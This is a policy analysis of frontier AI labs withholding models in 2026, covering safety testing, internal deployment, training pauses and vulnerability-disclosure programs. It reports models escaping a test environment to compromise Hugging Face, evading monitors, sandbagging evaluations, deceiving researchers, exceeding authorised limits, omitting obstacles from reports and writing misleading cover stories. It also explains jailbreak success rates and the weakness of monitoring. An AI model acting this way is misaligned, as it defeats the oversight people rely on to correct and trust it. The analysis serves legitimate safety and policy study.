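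| Around the model | Classifiers that detect abuse, and monitoring across conversations | Monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop its work |
| Access | Advanced cyber functions only for selected users | Behaviour tests and a limited trial before wider use by OpenAI's staff |
| Main published result | 91.5% of test requests refused, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts to attack forbidden targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol made them 56% of the time |

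OpenAI based the behaviour test on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had been running at the time, and surrounded them with tempting targets, so a model could either work on its task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards that normally apply, so the 56% figure doesn't show how often customers would see this behaviour.

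Zero failures doesn't mean that Astra is safe. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests without a failure, a true failure rate of up to 3% would still have been plausible. The test also closely copied an incident that OpenAI already knew about. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because the model may detect when it is being tested.

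A broader simulation by OpenAI is probably a better guide to everyday behaviour. It used more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but as with Mythos Preview, a model that misbehaves half as often can still do more harm if it is more skilled and people trust it with more.

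Meanwhile, monitoring had become a weaker protection. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and sometimes it could commit sabotage undetected too. OpenAI had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer rules overall. But monitoring is meant to catch the misbehavior that training fails to prevent, and Astra would be harder to catch in those cases.

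### What a 91.5% refusal rate is worth

The refusal figures come from tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. A single attempt succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 41% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt has the same chance q of success, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

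| Independent attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 65% | 16% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would discourage a casual user but do little to stop someone who can automate the attempts.

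Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. In the extreme case where each prompt either always works or never does, repeating one prompt ten times has the same 8.5% chance of success as trying it once. A skilled attacker does much better by learning from each refusal and changing the next prompt. Once a prompt works, the attacker can also reuse it or share it, so one person's success may be enough for thousands of people. But OpenAI makes Astra stricter with accounts that look risky, which could make the tenth attempt from one account harder than the first.

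The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may also overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI says in the system card that attacker programs wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the test somewhat fairer. Astra also improved on earlier models in a harder test, in which the attacker can adapt over a whole conversation and the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. This test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, and it doesn't require assuming that the attempts are independent.

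Refusals are also only one layer of protection, because OpenAI switched off its separate classifiers for these tests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the classifiers stop 95% of the harmful requests that Astra fails to refuse. One attempt would then succeed

0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%

of the time, and ten independent attempts about 4% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate and the same classifiers, ten attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. But layers can fail together. A request that looks like the work of an honest security researcher might deceive both the model and the classifier, and the real protection would then be weaker than the multiplication suggests.

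A successful jailbreak also may not lead to a successful attack, because the attacker may need many harmful answers in a row and OpenAI may notice the account before the work is finished. The 91.5% figure is best understood as evidence that one layer improved. It doesn't measure how likely Astra is to contribute to a serious attack.

### What the four weeks fixed

Astra still had its dangerous capability after the delay. In early August, OpenAI thought the model might be Critical, and by its release the company was sure. If anything, this strengthened the case for withholding Astra because of its capabilities.

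In those weeks, OpenAI completed the safeguards that this capability required. It wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested defences against both misuse and unauthorised acts. It then judged that these defences reduced the risk enough for release under its framework. The unfinished safeguards were a readiness problem, which the delay solved by OpenAI's own standard. The capability itself remained a problem, so OpenAI continued to withhold the most dangerous functions from most users.

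There is much less evidence that the delay made Astra behave better. OpenAI's main published comparisons are between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show whether Astra behaved better in September than in early August. OpenAI also attributes part of the improvement to changes in pretraining, which comes well before the final weeks of work on a model. Astra may already have behaved well when the delay began. OpenAI did add monitoring, but monitoring limits the effects of bad behaviour without making the model less prone to it.

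The two questions again point mainly to capability. OpenAI treats malicious users as a separate danger, so it would not have released an equally skilled but better-behaved Astra without protection against them. It had also already released GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model that behaved worse in the tests, although customers used Sol with additional safeguards.

However, Astra's skill also meant that its behaviour had to meet a higher standard. OpenAI therefore had to protect against both misuse by users and harmful behaviour by the model itself, and success with one could not make up for failure with the other.

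The companies' written rules had little to do with how much they withheld. Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, yet it kept the entire model from the public and took nine weeks to release an equivalent with filters. OpenAI's framework did require it to improve Astra's safeguards. Once OpenAI judged these sufficient, it had met the requirement, and it was selling most of the model's abilities within four weeks of the first warning.

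### The next versions of Astra

Later that month, OpenAI withheld a version of Astra because of its behaviour. It dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reported the company's confirmation. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) added that the model had tried to deceive researchers, and that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help.

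The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra separates the two reasons more clearly than the delay of GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI had shown a few weeks earlier that it would release a model with Critical cyber skills if the safeguards were ready, so dangerous skill alone can't explain the cancellation. The faults OpenAI named were in the model's behaviour. The new model's greater independence may have made them less tolerable, but OpenAI cancelled the release because the model behaved unsafely, which is one way a model can be unfinished.

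On capability, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's arrangement of having one product for general use and another for security work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reported on 5 November that OpenAI had launched a separate Astra model for research into software flaws.

Twelve days later OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next publicly released version of Astra. OpenAI again rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and for the first time rated one of its released models High for AI research. It also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted the limits on high-risk requests in response. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the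 monitors.

Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows with each model and the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. He has no direct measurement of this, but OpenAI did find more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests. The decline in jailbreak resistance is easier to interpret. The refusal training that had helped make GPT-6 Astra ready in September did not fully carry over to its successor two months later, so OpenAI had to repair part of the same protection again.

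## Can a model withheld from the public be used safely inside the company?

Anthropic and OpenAI kept using the models they withheld from the public in 2026. Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI continued any work on Astra that met its new security rules. Internal deployment suits a model withheld for its capabilities much better than one withheld for its behaviour.

Suppose that one in 100,000 users would try to use Heron, the imaginary programming model, for a serious attack. If the company sells Heron to 10 million people, about 100 of them will try. If only its 2,000 employees can use it, there is a 98% chance that none will. But Heron also switches off its monitoring tool in one of every 50 long tasks, whether the user is an employee or a customer. If employees give it 1,000 long tasks a day, the company can expect about 20 such incidents a day on the computers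 where it is building its next model.

Some misuse also remains possible. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter, and the company can't shut that copy down. OpenAI added encryption and other protection for model weights for this reason when it began to restrict Astra. An employee with a grudge, or one working for a foreign government, may be able to use versions unavailable to customers, such as those without safeguards. Few people are in this position, but each could do far more damage than an ordinary customer.

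### Two threat models for internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues examined how companies use AI models internally. Apollo later advised Anthropic against using an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally. The paper's authors expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, perhaps for as long as the models were in use. A company can get further ahead of its competitors by using its models to automate its AI research, and may gain more from that than from selling access to them.

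An internal model can differ from a public one in ways that matter for safety. It may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and some employees and other AI systems may have special access to it. The company is also likely to use it for its most valuable work, especially AI research.

In the first of the report's two threat scenarios, people lose control of the model. A company assigns AI research to a model without knowing that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company might even use it in place of its safety researchers. The people who ought to notice a problem increasingly depend on the model to look for one. The model doesn't have to break out to gain resources, because the company gives it access to more and more of them for its work.

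In the second scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that one company gets far ahead of everyone else without outsiders finding out. Its leaders could then accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The danger comes from the model's capabilities, and the model may do exactly what its owners want. Withholding it from the public makes this danger worse, because a release would at least let outsiders see what the model could do.

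When the report appeared, there was no public evidence either way on how carefully companies checked their internal models, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. There is now some evidence for parts of the first scenario, since internal models have evaded restrictions and hidden what they did, but those incidents are far from a sustained plan to gain control. The secrecy in the second scenario is harder to assess, because companies like to advertise their internal models but choose which results to advertise. Mills gives the example of an unreleased version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

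Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for scheming before internal use and giving employees different levels of access based on need. They also want companies to set up a board and a team to oversee internal use, share critical information with selected government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies. They draw on industries that handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, where risk assessments and access limits also apply within the organisation. By comparison, OpenAI applies its legal governance framework to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

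### Anthropic's 24-hour review and Model 2

Anthropic did something close to the first of these recommendations with Mythos Preview. It spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version before allowing its staff to use it widely. Without such a review, a company can begin using a new model internally simply because it is available and people want to try it.

Anthropic could run many tests at once during its one-day review and so find common faults quickly, but no single test could last longer than a day. Even many parallel tests would miss a fault that first appears on the third day of a task, as might happen with a model like the long-running one that OpenAI had to pause. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during staff use, which suggests that a one-day review can miss a lot and that the monitoring afterwards matters at least as much.

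In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it also had a stronger model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described the company's latest risk report, which identified the model only as "Model 2". Staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for programming, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

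Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. This may well be true, since a company learns from many versions and has no reason to turn each into a product. But Anthropic did not cite dangerous capabilities or bad behaviour in this explanation for keeping Model 2 in-house, and the explanation is little help in judging the risk. Once employees rely on a model for everyday work, its mistakes have the same consequences whether or not the company calls it exploratory.

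In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models. If Model 2 had been public, customers and outside researchers would soon have supplied some of the missing evidence. Instead, Anthropic had to rely mostly on its own staff.

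### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The models harmed an outside company even though OpenAI had not released them to customers.

OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

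OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its announcement, it named two developments that made the work more urgent, first the Hugging Face incident and then Astra's possible Critical rating. OpenAI was therefore responding both to the faults in behaviour and containment that the incident exposed and to concerns about Astra's capabilities.

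OpenAI held back its largest planned training run so it could use smaller runs to study how the model behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. That reason concerns readiness, even though the fully trained model didn't exist yet. The run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal programming agents and its largest training runs and had left out some other training and testing in which models used tools. The new rules covered all such reinforcement learning and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause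 the work. A model could therefore keep running for up to about an hour after detection.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. A competitor without monitoring could do about a fifth more of the same work on the same chips.

OpenAI now checks a model's behaviour before wide internal use as well. It put Astra through behaviour tests and a limited trial before letting more staff use it. In November, it listed alignment testing and close monitoring as its protections for internal deployment in general.

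Anthropic did not pause training in August, saying its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But by 25 September, both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Four days later, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI had just announced a pause in training its latest models after more agents had behaved unexpectedly. IT之家 did not say how long the pause would last or which models it covered.

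### What staff told Axios in November

Mills's article of 24 November suggests that these measures had not reassured everyone. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to her anonymously. They said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers had no technical way to control the most advanced ones. Some insiders thought they would find one, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

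The sources raised two main concerns. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also showed less of their reasoning, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people and systems monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

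An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

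Two dozen sources are hard to dismiss, but readers can't tell how many worked on safety, how many came from each company, or which models they had used. Some also accused executives of being out of touch or feared they would put profit first, and people make such complaints more freely when they are anonymous. Still, neither company denies in its quoted reply that staff have these doubts.

Some people favour keeping the best models inside the companies and selling products built with them for science, mathematics or business. This would be reasonable if the main danger were malicious customers. It poorly addresses the sources' other fear, that developers will lose control of their models, because an uncontrolled model would still be operating inside the company, with better access than any customer could give it. If those who want to stop training are right that control is failing, their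 position is more consistent.

### Safety cases before training

In September, OpenAI proposed moving part of the decision to an earlier stage by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, like those Google DeepMind reviews before some releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case is meant to justify deploying a system in a particular setting, but OpenAI's proposal would apply while the system is still in training.

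卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team explains how its training discourages misaligned behaviour and how it will contain and monitor the model. Another member of staff then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. This is stronger than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which gives its safety advisers no veto over a release.

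Under the guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company should have a plan for stopping every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish the results. It should also count a run's safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for it.

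IT之家 also mentions a requirement to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models' answers. This matters for internal deployment because by the time a company discovers that a model has been deceptive and switches it off, it may already have trained a successor on thousands of that model's answers.

The strongest objection is that nobody yet knows how to supply the evidence a good safety case needs. Cotra, who contributed to an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by the evaluation group METR, made this argument three days before OpenAI published its guidelines. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean the model has learned to do well on that test. Companies' claims about safety are also too general for outsiders to verify or disprove.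 Cotra would rather companies and outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence than check arguments based on the little there is.

OpenAI concedes part of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubting that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The vetoes don't solve the problem, because the same misleading test can persuade all the senior leaders. Much of the procedure is still useful even if the safety case is weak. A training run can pause automatically even if nobody has proved that the model is safe, and a dissent report may be most valuable when there is little evidence. But an approved safety case doesn't prove that training is safe.

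### Limits on how capable a model may become

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This ground for withholding a model rests on capability alone, since it would apply even if the model behaved perfectly and nobody misused it.

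Under their second principle, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants companies to follow the same rules because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

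To help judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of N pieces, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came i-th, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, which is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, but comparisons are fair only if the models predict the same text, divided into pieces the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around.

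In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is the most serious objection to the proposal. The limits can move as people become more confident in safety methods, and OpenAI hasn't specified the exact threshold or how a developer would pass it. A company that wanted to continue could always report that its confidence had grown.

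A limit can still constrain companies even if it can be moved. Regulators forbid the sale of each new medicine until the evidence for it is good enough, which works because the manufacturer doesn't decide when that is. Before OpenAI's proposal could stop anyone, it would need to set a numerical limit and have someone other than the developer decide when to move it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he wants to slow AI development rather than halt it. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Shared limits face the same difficulty, since they restrain only the developers that accept them. According to *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how much smarter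 than people it becomes.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to prevent the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model immediately starts work on the next, and to give people time to study the new model first. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei refers to a period of 60 days or more.

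A delay slows progress more when models would otherwise produce their successors quickly. If a company waits D days before starting any work on a new model's successor, and the model then takes T days to produce it, the company can complete 365/(T + D) cycles a year.

| Days to produce the next model | Cycles a year with no delay | With a 14-day delay | With a 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
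| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 |

The 14-day rule makes little difference to a slow development cycle but cuts the pace of a weekly one by two-thirds. These figures overstate the effect, because employees and older models can keep working on the successor during the delay. The rule also covers only research on capabilities. A new model can still write other software for Anthropic on its first day, and the company has to decide which software counts as helping to build the next model.

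## Does withholding a capable model reduce harm, and what does it cost?

Withholding a dangerous model can give defenders time to use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls this a "defenders window", a phrase from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first for this reason.

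The argument assumes that the lead lasts long enough to be useful, that repairs keep pace with discoveries, that the people who can make those repairs get access, and that neither the model nor the list of unrepaired flaws it has found leaks in the meantime. The cyber cases of 2026 are the best test so far of these assumptions.

### How long the lead lasted

In April, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, expected other companies to release models similar to Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. OpenAI had a similar model, GPT-5.5, the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, saw some of its largest jumps ever in these two models. Both exceeded the trend AISI had estimated in February, when it found that these skills were doubling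 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

The head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model without effective protection, most likely through open weights. A rival's closed model doesn't end it by itself, because the developer can still filter requests and ban users. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI cautioned that these results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April.

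Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. By the end of the month anyone could download the model, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close on the published tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos Preview scored 83%, though each developer reported its own result and the set-ups may differ. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). According to KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, which used the same base model. The improvement came from further training, so a rival can close much of a gap without pretraining a new model.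 However, Z.ai conceded that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete attacks.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already published its own assessment, which also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. There was therefore a lead over an unprotected model, but it was shorter than Graham's lowest estimate.

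### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has followed the ledger since the start, called the results "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by 2 November, and its ledger marked 217 of them as fixed.

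KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found a second, higher total of 629 flaws for which maintainers had published fixes, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic's report.

| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Repaired by maintainers, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
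| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The higher total is the better measure of safety, since users benefit from a repair no matter who records it. Most of the findings are only candidates. Outside security firms had checked about 6,400 of them and confirmed 94%, but it's unknown how many of the rest are real. It is fairer to measure repairs against the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, who had fixed about 12% of them. In early June, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%.

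Even on the more generous count, Anthropic's models found nearly 1,500 new candidate flaws a week between early September and November, while maintainers repaired about 26. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the flaws already reported to them.

The number of people available to check and repair vulnerabilities limits how many get fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes over 29,000 candidates, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Anthropic then offered maintainers a free scanner, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked for everything. This moves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers, and false reports leave them less time for repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed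 34 by early November, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity.

Claude also overstated how serious its findings were. Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

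However, these counts leave out the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software without reporting them to the ledger, which may be the most successful part of Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues wrote that defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, according to the technology site devtake. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), although many of these may be minor. An organisation that owns the code, pays its programmers and has the model can evidently repair a lot in a few months.

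### When a longer delay helps

A made-up example shows how the length of the lead and the pace of repair interact. The world's important software contains 12,000 serious flaws that a new model could find, and programmers add 40 more every week. Defenders with the model find 300 a week and repair r of them. After a lead of L weeks, the number they have found but not repaired is

(300 − r)L,

and the number still open, including those nobody has found, is

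12,000 + (40 − r)L.

| Repairs a week | Weeks of lead | Found but not repaired | All flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 5,200 | 12,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 10,400 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 40 | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| 250 | 20 | 1,000 | 7,800 |
| 250 | 40 | 2,000 | 3,600 |

With 100 repairs a week, doubling the lead would leave attackers 1,200 fewer open flaws to find, so the longer delay helps, though slowly. The backlog also doubles, from 4,000 to 8,000, but those flaws were already there. With 40 repairs a week, defenders only keep up with new mistakes. Another 20 weeks then does not reduce the number of open flaws, and it adds 5,200 entries to a list that would be valuable to a thief.

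A longer delay reduces the number of open flaws only if flaws are fixed faster than new ones appear. Faster repair can also help more than a longer delay. In the example, 250 repairs a week for 20 weeks leaves fewer flaws open than 100 a week for 40 weeks.

Some flaws are more dangerous than others. Defenders who repair the worst ones first benefit more from the early weeks of a delay than from the later ones, which favours a short delay over a long one. But an attacker may need only one flaw to break in, so halving the number of unrepaired flaws doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

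Nobody knows how many new flaws the world's programmers add each week, so Glasswing's position in this table is uncertain. For open-source software, though, another four weeks of lead at last autumn's pace would have yielded about 100 repairs and 6,000 more candidate flaws. Money for maintainers would probably have helped more than extra time. A longer lead would have helped a company like Mozilla much more, because it can fix flaws quickly once they are found.

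### Who had the model, and who else could get it

The eleven named Glasswing partners were all American organisations, most of them very large. A good argument for starting with them is that when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, the update protects a small clinic that has never heard of Mythos. But the clinic has to install the update, and some defenders look after equipment they can't easily update.

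In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would face a wave of attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In October, Anthropic launched a programme for firms that defend industrial systems and a scanner for open-source projects (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). GLM-5.3 had been available for about six weeks by then, so these defenders had lost much of their head start.

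Wider access would have made the model harder to protect. An outsider who got into a partner's account could use the model until the developer noticed, and that risk grows with the number of partners. If each of 200 organisations had a 0.5% chance a month of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such breach in a given month would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Anthropic had trouble keeping secrets about Mythos Preview even before the launch, when *Fortune* obtained a draft of the announcement. In one test, researchers asked an early snapshot to break out of its isolated environment and email Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that he received the email. The snapshot also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it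 to do. Neither the leak nor the test gave outsiders the model itself. But a successful thief would keep quiet, so a lack of public reports doesn't show that the weights are safe.

Undisclosed findings can also lose their value without a leak. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it discloses a serious flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to separate models now discovering the same bugs more often. Garrity had warned in September that findings would lose their value in this way, and pointed to 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them. If he is right about the cause, the jump in duplicates since then continues the same trend.

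### Did attacks fall?

Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year, but the number that attackers exploited had not grown. By November, he could credit 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that had been exploited. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco reports, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

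These observations fit both the view that the danger was exaggerated and the view that the head start worked, since attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already found and repaired. It may also be too early to draw either conclusion. Planning an attack takes time, victims may not notice for months, and they rarely learn which model the attacker used. No one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026, so the evidence can't establish how much harm the delay prevented. It does count against the most alarming forecasts of what would happen as soon as an open model caught up.

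### What withholding costs, and who pays

Withholding a model most directly hurts people who would have used it for something harmless. Testers told Anthropic that they could leave Mythos Preview to work on a task unattended for many hours, which they had never been able to do before. Programmers and scientists outside the programme had to wait nine weeks for a public version with filters.

Some of that loss probably came from a shortage of computing capacity rather than from caution, since Anthropic may not have had enough to sell the model widely. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic charged partners five times as much as for Opus 4.6 and was already limiting its customers at busy hours. Once filters can block exploits, the loss also shrinks, because biologists and accountants rarely need them. The remaining loss falls mostly on honest security researchers without approved access.

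Access was also unequal. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the partners, sell security products, and smaller competitors had to compete with them without the model. Foreign companies and governments depended on an American company for access and, during the export controls in June, on the American government. Repairs to shared software such as Linux protect everyone, which is the usual reply to this objection, but they don't protect a program that a ministry wrote for its own tax records.

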